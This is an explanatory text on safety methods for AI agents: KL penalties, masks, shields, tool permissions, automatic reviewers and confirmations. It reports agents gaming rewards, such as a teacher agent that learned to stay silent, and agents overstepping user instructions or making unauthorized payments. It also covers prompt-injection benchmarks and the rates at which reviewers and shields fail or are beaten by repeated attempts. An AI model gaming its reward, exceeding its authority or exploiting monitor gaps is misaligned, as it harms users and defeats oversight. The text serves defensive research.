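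*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that a strong penalty for departing from the base policy gives good results only if that policy or the score is already fairly good, while a weak penalty lets the agent exploit the score's mistakes.

### When the base policy is an imitation

The base policy of a language model is usually a model that has learned to predict what people write, rather than a trusted person. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this difference can make the penalty ineffective.

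Suppose a person never pays an account the user did not name. An imitator trained on 1,000 orders the person handled can't rule out such a payment, so it might reasonably give it a probability of one in 1,000. An agent that makes the payment once in 1,000 orders then matches the imitator exactly and incurs no penalty. But its divergence from the person is infinite, because it does something the person never would.

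The uncertainty is greatest in new situations. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every computer program as a possible description of the person and gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program that describes the person well. Write a variant that behaves identically until some event happens for the first time and maximizes the agent's reward from then on.
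2. The variant is longer only by the bits needed to describe the event, the reward and a search for good actions. Suppose this takes 20 bits. The variant then has about a millionth of the original program's weight.
3. Since the event has never happened, both programs have predicted the person's behaviour equally well. No amount of past data can change their relative weight.
4. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives reward-maximizing behaviour a chance of roughly one in a million.
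5. An agent that switches to this behaviour pays about 20 bits, or 14 nats, of divergence for the rest of its life. Once it has switched, the imitator increasingly expects it to continue, so continuing costs little.

More training data helps very slowly. As the data grows, some simple events that had never happened occur, but the complexity of the simplest event that still hasn't happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

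The argument matters most if near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example because the agent could get it only by taking control of its own reward. It also concerns an ideal imitator that no computer could run. A quantilizer over whole plans would do better with the same imitator, since with q at 0.1 it could raise a one in a million chance to at most one in 100,000, though that is still higher than the person's chance of zero.

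Other measures of distance can be worse than KL divergence. If the designer instead limits the total probability that the agent may shift from one set of actions to another, a limit of 1% would let the agent take its highest-scoring action an extra 1% of the time, even if a perfect copy of the person would never take it. A finite KL divergence at least rules out any action the copy would never take.

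### A teacher who stops talking

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines and served as the base policy. A separate program scored how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward was the sum of the scores. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, over which the agent could diverge from the base policy by a total of at most 10 or 20 nats.

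With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and gave a reward of 0.5, so the agent could collect reward steadily through a long series of empty replies. It used much of its allowance on the first few empty lines. Mixtral then predicted more of them, so staying silent used little of what remained. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it also became quieter, but the allowance was too small for it to stay silent throughout.

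With an allowance of 10 nats, an agent can always produce a pattern that has a one in 22,000 chance under the base policy. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was much further from real people than from the base model that imitates them. When another language model compared transcripts, it picked the untrained base model over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

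Spreading the same allowance over a longer conversation did not help. Empty replies were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. Developers who watch only the average divergence per token could miss this. The experiment supports the theory's claim that an agent can exploit simple patterns with little divergence. It does not show an agent waiting for a new event, and the harm it produced, a rude teacher, was not catastrophic.

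### Asking when the imitator is unsure

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible descriptions of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. It asks for help with the remaining probability.

| Action | Description A | Description B | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the listed eggs | 90% | 80% | 80% |
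| Buy a near substitute | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Pay an account the user did not name | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Ask for help | | | 10% |

If one of the descriptions is true, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any limit on divergence from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person. For example, if the person never makes a certain payment, the agent never makes it either. As with the mentor agent, requests for help become rare over time. The sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite, which still allows the agent to ask on about 1% of steps after a million steps.

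Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a real language model, so its practical value is untested. Several separately trained models could stand in for the set of descriptions, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same possibility.

### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

The KL penalty can also fail when the base policy is trustworthy, if the reward model occasionally makes enormous mistakes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is named after Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper writes the reward as the true value of a reply plus an error. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding a size *t* eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *t*.

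Suppose that under the base policy, the chance of an error above *t* is 1/*t*³, so an error above 1,000 has a one-in-a-billion chance. An agent that produces such errors 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of reward on average, while diverging from the base policy by 0.15 nats. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 replies, it still gains at least 10 points, and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed error, an agent can reach any average reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, without its replies becoming more valuable.

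If the chance of an error above *t* were e^(−*t*), the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 nats in both cases. For such light-tailed errors, limiting the divergence does limit the average error. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper bound, weakening the penalty raises the replies' true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues say that independence probably fails in practice.

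Tests suggest that current reward models may escape the worst case. One 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model were roughly bell-shaped, with no sign of a heavy tail. A search for overrated token sequences also found little. Using the best of them 1% of the time would require a divergence of over 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.03. But the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and later reward models may behave differently.

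A designer can rule out the problem by capping the reward. A cap works well for a grocery agent, since no order of eggs should earn an enormous reward. It works less well for a stock-trading agent, because real profits and losses are heavy-tailed, and an agent with a capped reward would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

Another solution is to change the measure of distance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α:

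*D*_α(π‖π₀) = log( Σ π₀(*a*) × (π(*a*)/π₀(*a*))^α ) / (α − 1)

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. As α grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two policies, which a quantilizer caps. A higher order gives more weight to the actions whose probability has risen the most. The table applies three orders to the agent that seeks huge errors.

| Errors sought | Chance before | Chance after | KL (order 1) | Order 2 | Largest ratio (infinite order) |
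|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 11.5 nats | 16.1 nats |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | 18.4 nats | 29.9 nats |

An exploit that seeks rarer errors needs less divergence from the trusted behaviour as measured by KL, but more as measured by the other two. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make an action at most ten times as likely as it was under the trusted behaviour, a log ratio of 2.3 nats, so it rules out the exploits in both rows.

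Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite for a family of heavy tails that thin out somewhat faster than the one in this example. They also ran experiments with artificial heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks that searched for overrated token sequences. In these experiments, higher Rényi orders reduced reward inflation and kept the reward closer to a more trusted score than KL did.

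Another option is to correct the reward model itself. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to avoid overestimating unfamiliar replies, and reports that a language model trained on it needed no KL penalty to avoid exploiting the reward. With an ordinary reward model, removing the penalty made the results much worse. Pessimism lets the agent improve on the base policy by any amount, but it doesn't protect against a harmful reply that the reward model still overrates. A cap on the distance from the base policy would still limit how often the agent gives that reply.

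## Whitelists and shields: removing actions in advance

Keeping an agent close to trusted behaviour makes harmful actions rare but does not rule them out. If the designer knows that an action is unacceptable, they can remove it from the options before the agent samples. The agent then cannot choose it, however high the temperature or the action's score.

### Masking an action

Masking sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to one. If the forbidden actions had a total probability of *m*, the new probability of each permitted action is

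π′(*a*|*s*) = π(*a*|*s*) / (1 − *m*)

*Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) gives a simple example in which masking one of three equally likely actions raises the probability of each remaining action from a third to a half. Programs usually mask an action by replacing its score with minus infinity, or a huge negative number, before applying softmax.

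The table applies three masks to the grocery agent at temperature 1.

| | No mask | Wrong seller masked | Wrong seller and six dozen masked | Only the listed eggs masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the listed eggs | 86.7% | 86.7% | 88.1% | 0% |
| Buy a near substitute | 11.7% | 11.7% | 11.9% | 87.9% |
| Buy six dozen | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0% | 11.9% |
| Pay the wrong seller | 0.029% | 0% | 0% | 0.22% |
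| Expected loss | $0.78 | $0.63 | $0.24 | $5.82 |
| Worst case | $500 | $25 | $2 | $500 |

Masking the wrong seller hardly changes the rest of the policy, but it cuts the worst loss from $500 to $25. It also works no matter how wrong the agent's scores are. If a fraudulent page raises the wrong seller's score to 6, the agent pays the fraudster in 70% of orders without the mask and in none with it. Token truncation doesn't protect against this, because it drops tokens for being unlikely, regardless of which order they belong to.

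The last column shows how a mask can backfire. Suppose the listed eggs sell out and the designer masks only the action of buying them. The agent must then pick from the remaining actions, which makes it 7.5 times as likely to pay the wrong seller.

A mask also affects what an agent learns. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) shows that the gradient for a masked action's score is zero, so that training step does not adjust the score directly. The agent therefore never learns from experience that the action is bad, and may take it if a designer removes the mask after training.

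### Whitelists and blacklists

A blacklist permits every action except those it lists, while a whitelist permits only those it lists. The two would be equivalent if someone could write down every possible action. They differ on actions nobody thought of, which a blacklist permits and a whitelist blocks.

Suppose a shop adds a button that turns a single order into a monthly subscription. A blacklist containing "pay the wrong seller" and "buy six dozen" would let the agent press the button, but a whitelist containing "buy the listed eggs" and "buy a near substitute" would not. A blacklist of drugs would have stopped the Random Darknet Shopper from buying ecstasy, but not from buying the fire-brigade keys. A whitelist of books, clothes and household goods would have stopped both purchases, but it would still have allowed the counterfeit jeans, because list entries usually cover more than their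 author intended.

Gaps in a whitelist make the agent refuse actions it should take, which is usually better than the harm caused by gaps in a blacklist. A user will notice that the eggs they ordered have not arrived and can add the missing entry. Refusing is not better when doing nothing is dangerous, as it is for a car that has to brake.

### How a shield works

Some actions are harmful only because of what can follow. Letting an unknown shop store a card number costs nothing at first, but the shop can then charge the card at any time, and the agent may be unable to stop it. A shield is a component that works out such consequences in advance and blocks the actions that lead to them.

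Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain the method with a delivery drone that flies over a grid in the wind and must not hit a building:

1. Write a model of the environment. It lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and every result an action could have. It can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as the drone's destination.
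2. Write the safety rule and mark every state that breaks it as unsafe.
3. Mark a state as dangerous if, whatever the agent does there, the environment could move it to a marked state. In one cell next to a building, the drone can fly north or east, but the wind could blow it into the building either way.
4. Repeat the third step until it adds no more states.
5. In each remaining state, permit only the actions whose every possible result is also an unmarked state.

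In the shopping example, any state in which an unknown shop has the card number is dangerous, so the shield blocks the agent from saving the number there, even though no money has moved yet.

A pre-shield gives the agent the list of safe actions before it chooses, like a mask that changes with the situation. A post-shield replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one after the agent chooses. A post-shield is easier to add to an existing agent, but it can disrupt learning if the reward is credited to the wrong action. If the agent picks A and the shield carries out B, the training program should credit the reward to B.

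If the model is correct and the agent starts in an unmarked state, it will never reach an unsafe one during or after training, because every unmarked state has at least one permitted action and every permitted action leads to another unmarked state. The guarantee holds for any policy, random or not, so there is no need to estimate how often the agent would have chosen badly.

A shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a drone out of any state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that the drone's vision system classifies an object correctly. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most shields rely on the designer knowing how the environment behaves, which is seldom the case. Its own shields use a range of probabilities learned from samples and guarantee safety with high confidence for the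 worst probabilities in that range.

### Shields that allow some risk

An absolute shield can be too strict to use. For example, a drone can never entirely rule out that another aircraft will fly into it, so the shield might block every action. A probabilistic shield instead permits an action if the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps is at most ε, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.

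That assumption leaves a loophole. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, the limit is a 10% chance of disaster over four steps. At each step, action A is safe and action B has a 10% chance of disaster. The shield permits B at every step because the agent could still choose A from then on, but an agent that takes B all four times has a 34% chance of disaster.

A stricter shield could count the risk the agent has already taken, much as Sauté RL tracks a remaining safety budget. Könighofer and colleagues prefer to avoid such shields because they are hard to compute and block actions because of past risks that did no harm. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that an earlier probabilistic method gave no formal guarantee for the policy as a whole, and proposes a method with stricter guarantees.

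A little permitted risk can help an agent learn. Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone in a simulation where the wind had a 5% chance of displacing it at each step. With ε at 0, the drone took a long detour around the buildings and earned a lower final reward. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings, keeping slightly farther from them than a drone without a shield. It also learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or a zero-risk shield, apparently because the shield kept it from exploring hopeless routes. A shield can also hinder learning, since an agent sometimes learns something useful from unsafe states.

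### Permissions for tools and arguments

Shields can handle models with billions of states, but nobody has a model of the open web. A shield needs a model of the environment and a safety rule to check against it, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) observes that an agent built on a language model typically has neither. Designers therefore usually settle for checking each tool call, a structured request such as "pay" with a recipient and an amount as arguments.

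Permissions can apply at several levels. Permitting the "pay" tool lets the agent pay anyone. Permitting only certain websites is stricter, but a marketplace has good and bad sellers at the same address. A rule on the tool's arguments can require that the recipient be the seller the user named and that the quantity be twelve, which prevents the grocery agent from paying the wrong seller or ordering six dozen eggs.

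A sandbox is an isolated environment that contains only the files and connections its designer puts in it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, describes sandboxes as safe but laborious. Each new ability must be configured, and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a system whose policies set finer limits on which files, web addresses and function arguments an agent may use.

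Designers often write such rules as code. In *AgentSpec* (2025), each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a payment could trigger a rule that checks whether the amount is above some threshold and, if so, asks the user to confirm. *MENTOR* (2026) adapts both kinds of shield to language models. One version blocks a bad tool call and explains why in the tool's reply, but small models may not follow the explanation. The other changes the next-token probabilities while the model writes a tool's name or arguments.

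No single list suits every task, because sending an email is part of some tasks and a leak in others. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a separate policy for each task and blocks any call that matches no rule. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes to the policy. A solver checks whether the new policy would permit anything the old one did not. If so, the change needs approval, as 6% of updates did in the paper's tests.

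Those tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the emails, files and web pages that an agent reads. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, even when every proposal to widen the agent's permissions was approved automatically. With a simpler defence that allowed or removed whole tools, more attacks succeeded and the agent completed fewer of the users' tasks.

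*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) adds a check on where an argument came from. Its program refuses a payment if the recipient's account appears only in untrusted text, such as a web page, but allows the payment if the user also named that account. The table includes AgentCap's results on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, a similar benchmark, as well as tests of Progent and a third system, NOMOS (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026).

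| Defence | Test | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it | Change in tasks completed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo banking, Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% | 5.6% | −16.7 points |
| NOMOS | AgentDojo banking, Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% | 0.0% | −8.3 points |
| AgentCap | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | −3.1 points |
| AgentCap | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0.0% | −7.2 points |
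| AgentCap | InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | −11.7 points |
| AgentCap | InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0.0% | −5.9 points |

Each system does best in its own makers' tests. Shi and colleagues found that Progent barely reduced the number of completed tasks, but Yu and colleagues found a large reduction with a smaller model. Their banking test had only 16 harmless tasks, too few to show that NOMOS really completes more of them than Progent.

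The zeros also apply only to the attacks tested. The programs block every call their policies forbid, but a policy may fail to forbid a harmful call that the test does not include. According to Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, some of the attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o used arguments the policy did not restrict or text it had not marked as untrusted. Others needed only a written reply, which no check on tool calls can stop. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the same criticism of Progent, that its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies.

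### Turning written policies into rules

Many companies already have written policies, such as an airline's rules on changing bookings. NOMOS uses a language model to turn such a document into rules that ordinary code enforces. In a simulated airline, 66.3% of an agent's changes to bookings or other records broke the policy without these rules, and 2.6% did with them. The figure without the rules drops to 36.8% under a looser reading of the policy's confirmation requirement. In a simulated shop, the rules reduced the share of changes that broke the policy from 30.8% to 6.9%.

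The first rules the model wrote were often unusable. It turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had been authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could do nothing. Only 10 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 5 of 53 for the shop remained after automatic checks. Another rule, from an earlier trial, blocked 95.9% of the calls it applied to in runs where the agent had done its task correctly.

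Good rules can help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Yu et al., 2026) reports that a small model's success rate on the same airline test rose from 29.6% to 42.0% with four hand-written checks. A wrong change to a booking can make the rest of the task impossible, so blocking it gives the agent another chance.

### The same click on different pages

A rule on tool calls works only if the call's arguments show what the call will do. An agent that controls a browser may have only one relevant action, "click", which can open a photograph on one page and buy a car on the next. Progent does not cover such actions. Forbidding clicks would make the agent useless, but a whitelist that permits them permits nearly everything.

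The rule must therefore consider the page and the click together. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) collected 4,939 actions from 193 websites and had people label each action as safe, low-risk or high-risk. Typing a review is safe, for example, but posting it is high-risk. The leading models of mid-2025 recognized fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions. Training a small model on the labels raised the share it recognized from 20% to 76%. Newer models may do better, but a classifier that judges what a click will do can still be wrong, so it does not provide the certainty of a mask.

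If a shop offers a structured ordering service, a designer can avoid the problem by giving the agent an "order" tool that takes the seller and quantity as arguments. But most websites are built for people using a mouse, so this option is often unavailable.

### Permitted actions that add up to harm

An agent allowed to order one dozen eggs can do so six times. Each order is on the whitelist, but together they have the same result as the forbidden order of six dozen. AgentCap's sample banking policy addresses this by making each payment permission valid for one call within 30 seconds. Spending caps are a cruder version of the same idea and limit the total spent.

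Actions can also be harmful in combination, as when an agent reads a customer's file and then sends an email that leaks it, though each step may be routine. AgentCap lets the designer forbid an agent from holding two permissions at once, but it turns a ban on three permissions together into a ban on every pair, which also blocks harmless pairs. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) instead tracks where each piece of data came from, so a rule can block only the emails that contain something from the file. Software can enforce such rules reliably once someone has written them. *ToolGuardian* (2026) classified all 20 of its test cases correctly, including 8 that involved combinations of actions, but the same people designed the cases and the rules together.

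Some harms build up over time. For example, a household robot might turn on the stove and then go out to fetch a parcel, which is dangerous only if it stays away too long. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that predicts such outcomes. From recorded runs, the monitor learns how often the agent moves from one simplified situation to another, such as from "stove off, robot in kitchen" to "stove on, robot in kitchen". It then calculates the probability that the run will stay safe. If this falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the run or warns the agent and lets it continue.

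| Response in household tasks | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Per 100 runs, stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevents 38 unsafe runs but loses 49 completed tasks, while warning it prevents 27 and loses 12. Which is better depends on how severe the harm is, because losing more completed dinners is justified to prevent a house fire but not a scorched pan.

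The predictions have no guarantee, because Wang and colleagues used 30 recorded runs per task and their formula requires at least 530. In a separate test on a driving simulator, a threshold of 0.3 caused no false alarms, but 0.5 caused them in 75% of safe cases and 0.7 in every safe case.

### Lists that permit almost everything

Users tend to lengthen a whitelist they find inconvenient. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule letting the agent run certain commands without asking, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About 5% permitted any command, and another 43% permitted interpreters such as Python, which is nearly the same thing because an interpreter will run whatever program the agent writes.

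A whitelist with overly broad rules blocks almost nothing. Claude Code's automatic mode now ignores the rules that Anthropic recognizes as too broad. This requires a list of such rules, which is itself a blacklist, and Anthropic's engineers concede that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

### Automatic reviewers

Many commands are too useful to forbid but too dangerous to allow in every case. Pushing code to a team's private repository is routine, but pushing it to a public one may be a leak. Two makers of coding agents therefore use a second model to review actions that their lists do not cover.

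In Claude Code, actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run without review. So do edits within the user's project, which the user can check later. Most other actions go to the reviewer, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's reasoning, so that reasoning cannot influence its decision.

Anthropic reports that the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but taken something the user had said as permission. In a later test with planted dangerous commands, the reviewer blocked 89% of them, while people asked to approve the same commands stopped 13.6%.

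BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary, reports much worse results from a harder test that varied how specific the user's request was and how far the damage could spread. The system missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones. The summary's figures imply that 51 of the dangerous actions never reached the reviewer because the earlier tiers let them through, so a better reviewer would not have caught them.

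In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that the reviewer in Cursor, another coding tool, blocks about 4% of the actions it sees, and that the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of conversations. They do not report how many dangerous actions the reviewer misses. In testing, they looked for cases that it allowed on some attempts and blocked on others, and adjusted its instructions to make it more consistent.

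A reviewer can make mistakes, so it lowers the probability of a bad action without reducing it to zero. If it missed 17% of the grocery agent's payments to the wrong seller, the rate of such payments would fall from 0.029% to about 0.005% of orders. Repeated attempts weaken this protection, because an agent that tried up to three times, with an independent 17% chance of passing each time, would get a bad action through 43% of the time. Claude Code limits repeated attempts by turning to the user after three blocks in a row.

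### What stricter rules cost

A stricter rule prevents more harm but blocks more legitimate work. Claude Code's reviewer has two stages, a fast filter and a slower check of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone would miss 6.6% of overstepping actions, compared with 17% for both stages together, but it would block 8.5% of ordinary actions, compared with 0.4%. If an agent attempts one dangerous action for every 1,000 harmless ones, using the filter alone would wrongly block about 780 more harmless actions for each additional dangerous action it stopped. Those extra blocks would be justified if the danger is losing a company's only database, but not if it is losing a scratch file.

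Designers can improve this trade-off by choosing more carefully what to restrict. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with a hazard analysis, a method from safety engineering. The designer lists the harms to prevent, works out how the agent could cause them, and only then writes rules on data flows and sequences of tool calls. Actions that don't contribute to those harms need no restriction.

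No such rule can settle every case. In the banking test of Yu and colleagues, NOMOS allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. In 8 of 288 attacks, the agent sent the money the attacker demanded to one of the user's existing payees, which the rule allowed. In another task, the user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the rule blocked the payment because the account number appeared only in that file. An attacker's account number would also appear only in a file, so telling the two apart requires knowing who really sent the bill, and often only the user knows that.

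## Web-browsing agents in use: errors, confirmations and reversibility

When only the user can tell a good payment from a bad one, the agent can ask before it pays. In a confirmation, the agent describes what it is about to do and waits for approval, so the user can stop a bad draw before it takes effect. A designer can also steer the agent towards reversible actions, which limits how long the damage from a bad draw lasts but does not make one less likely. Companies that offer web-browsing agents rely heavily on confirmations, and since 2025 some have published figures on how well they work.

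### What it takes to undo a mistake

Suppose the egg shop takes back unwanted boxes for a $3 fee. At temperature 1, the grocery agent still buys six dozen in 1.6% of its orders, but the mistake now costs $3 instead of $25, so the expected loss per order falls from $0.78 to $0.43. The worst case is still $500, because the agent can't get a refund from a fraudster.

The saving depends on the user noticing the mistake while the shop still accepts returns. A reversible mistake still takes time or money to undo, and harm can build up until someone does. Moving a medication reminder back to the right date takes seconds, but the user may already have missed a dose.

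### A formula for the remaining risk

Three numbers determine how much risk confirmations leave. The first is the rate of serious errors without any confirmations, *e*. The second is confirmation recall, *r*, the share of actions needing the user's approval for which the agent asks for it. The third is the chance that a user who is asked about a mistaken action carelessly approves it, *c*. Then

residual risk = *e* × [(1 − *r*) + *r* × *c*]

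The first term in the brackets covers the cases where the agent doesn't ask, and the second covers those where it asks and the user says yes anyway. The formula assumes that the agent is just as likely to ask when it is making a mistake as when it is not.

### Operator

OpenAI's first web-browsing agent, Operator, read web pages from screenshots and controlled a mouse and keyboard. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI gave the model 100 prompts similar to the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports 13 errors, eight of which a user could have reversed within a few minutes. The other five were hard to reverse or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a food delivery order with the wrong item.

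OpenAI then trained the model to ask before it finalized anything that affects the outside world, such as a purchase or an email. On 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, its average confirmation recall was 92%. If users catch every mistake they are asked about, the rate of serious errors falls from 5% to 5% × 0.08 = 0.4%. Someone who gave Operator one task a week would then have about a 19% chance of at least one serious error in a year, compared with 93% without confirmations.

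OpenAI puts the reduction in risk at about 90%. The formula gives 92% if users catch every mistake they see and 90% if they approve about 2% of them, so OpenAI seems to have assumed very attentive users. The error rate is also uncertain, because five serious errors in 100 tasks are compatible with a true rate from about 1.6% to 11%. That range would make the residual risk between 0.13% and 0.9%.

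Operator refused some tasks outright, including banking transactions and high-stakes decisions. On artificial examples, it refused 94% of the tasks it was supposed to refuse.

### Mistakes that the question does not catch

Independence is doubtful because the same misunderstanding can cause both the mistake and the failure to ask. An agent that mistakes a "Place order" button for a "Continue" button buys the eggs too early and doesn't ask first, because it doesn't realize it is placing an order. If Operator asked in only 60% of the tasks it got badly wrong, the residual risk would be 2%, five times the figure above. Its overall recall would still be 92% if it asked in 93.7% of the other tasks. A 5% error rate and 92% recall are compatible with any residual risk from 0% to 5%, even if users never approve a mistake.

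The agent's misunderstanding can also mislead the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator wrote that it had selected all the emails under a certain label and asked whether to delete them. If it had selected the wrong emails by mistake, it could have written the same message, and a user who trusted the description would have approved the deletion. Ordinary code can reduce this problem by building the question from the details of the pending action, such as the seller, quantity and price in the basket.

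Operator almost always copied random-looking strings, such as Bitcoin wallet addresses, by reading them off the screen, which led to errors. Few users would notice one wrong character in a long address.

A user may also approve the right action with the wrong scope. *Eliciting Unsafe Unintended Behaviors of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a request to create a remote login for someone named Charles, who may open only one folder. The agent should change the settings for Charles alone. If it changed them for everyone, a confirmation prompt such as "Apply the new login settings?" would not reveal the mistake. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) argue that safety tests have focused on malicious users and attackers and overlooked harmless requests like this one, where any harm comes from the context or the result.

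### ChatGPT agent

In May 2025, OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model, o3. OpenAI (2025) repeated the confirmation test and measured 94% recall overall and 100% for financial transactions. ChatGPT agent followed in July, with a browser, a terminal for running code, and access to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives its recall as 91.0%, close to the 90.8% and 92.1% it lists for the two versions of Operator. OpenAI says 91.0% is an underestimate because the test wrongly counted many cases as failures.

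For critical actions, recall was 100% for financial transactions, 100% for changing who can open a document, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. These figures matter more than the average to someone whose agent buys groceries. When recall is 100%, the formula reduces to *e* × *c*, so the remaining risk depends only on how often the agent is wrong and how carefully the user reads the confirmation.

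However, OpenAI does not say how many financial transactions were in the test. If there were 30, about the average for a category in Operator's test, the true failure rate could be almost 10%. ChatGPT agent also passed all eight manual tests for accidentally sharing sensitive data, but its true failure rate there could be as high as 31%.

Other safeguards became weaker. ChatGPT agent refused 89% of the high-stakes financial tasks it was supposed to refuse, such as transfers between accounts, while the two versions of Operator refused 92% and 98%. The agent may still ask the user to confirm a transfer it should have refused, so the user is more often the last check.

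### GPT-6 Astra

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI measured how often the agent's work ended badly rather than how often it asked for approval. The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used realistic applications for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. OpenAI designed the tasks to make mistakes likely, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be finished safely. It ran the models with and without the written confirmation policy that users get by default, which tells the agent when to stop for approval.

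| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

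The policy removed 57% of the bad outcomes for Sol, the older model, but only 12% for Astra. If it had also removed 57% for Astra, Astra's rate would have fallen to about 1.4% instead of 3.0%. One likely explanation is that Astra already avoids most of the mistakes the policy would catch, and makes the remaining ones when it doesn't detect a need to ask for confirmation. OpenAI had trained Astra to take care with consequential actions, so it may also have asked fairly often without the policy. In either case, a designer can't estimate the combined benefit of a better model and a confirmation policy by multiplying their separate effects.

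Astra's 4.3% rate of unauthorized transactions comes from a test built to cause mistakes, so Astra is probably not worse at asking about payments than the previous year's ChatGPT agent, which had 100% recall. A score near 100% on ordinary payments is weak evidence of how an agent will handle confusing ones.

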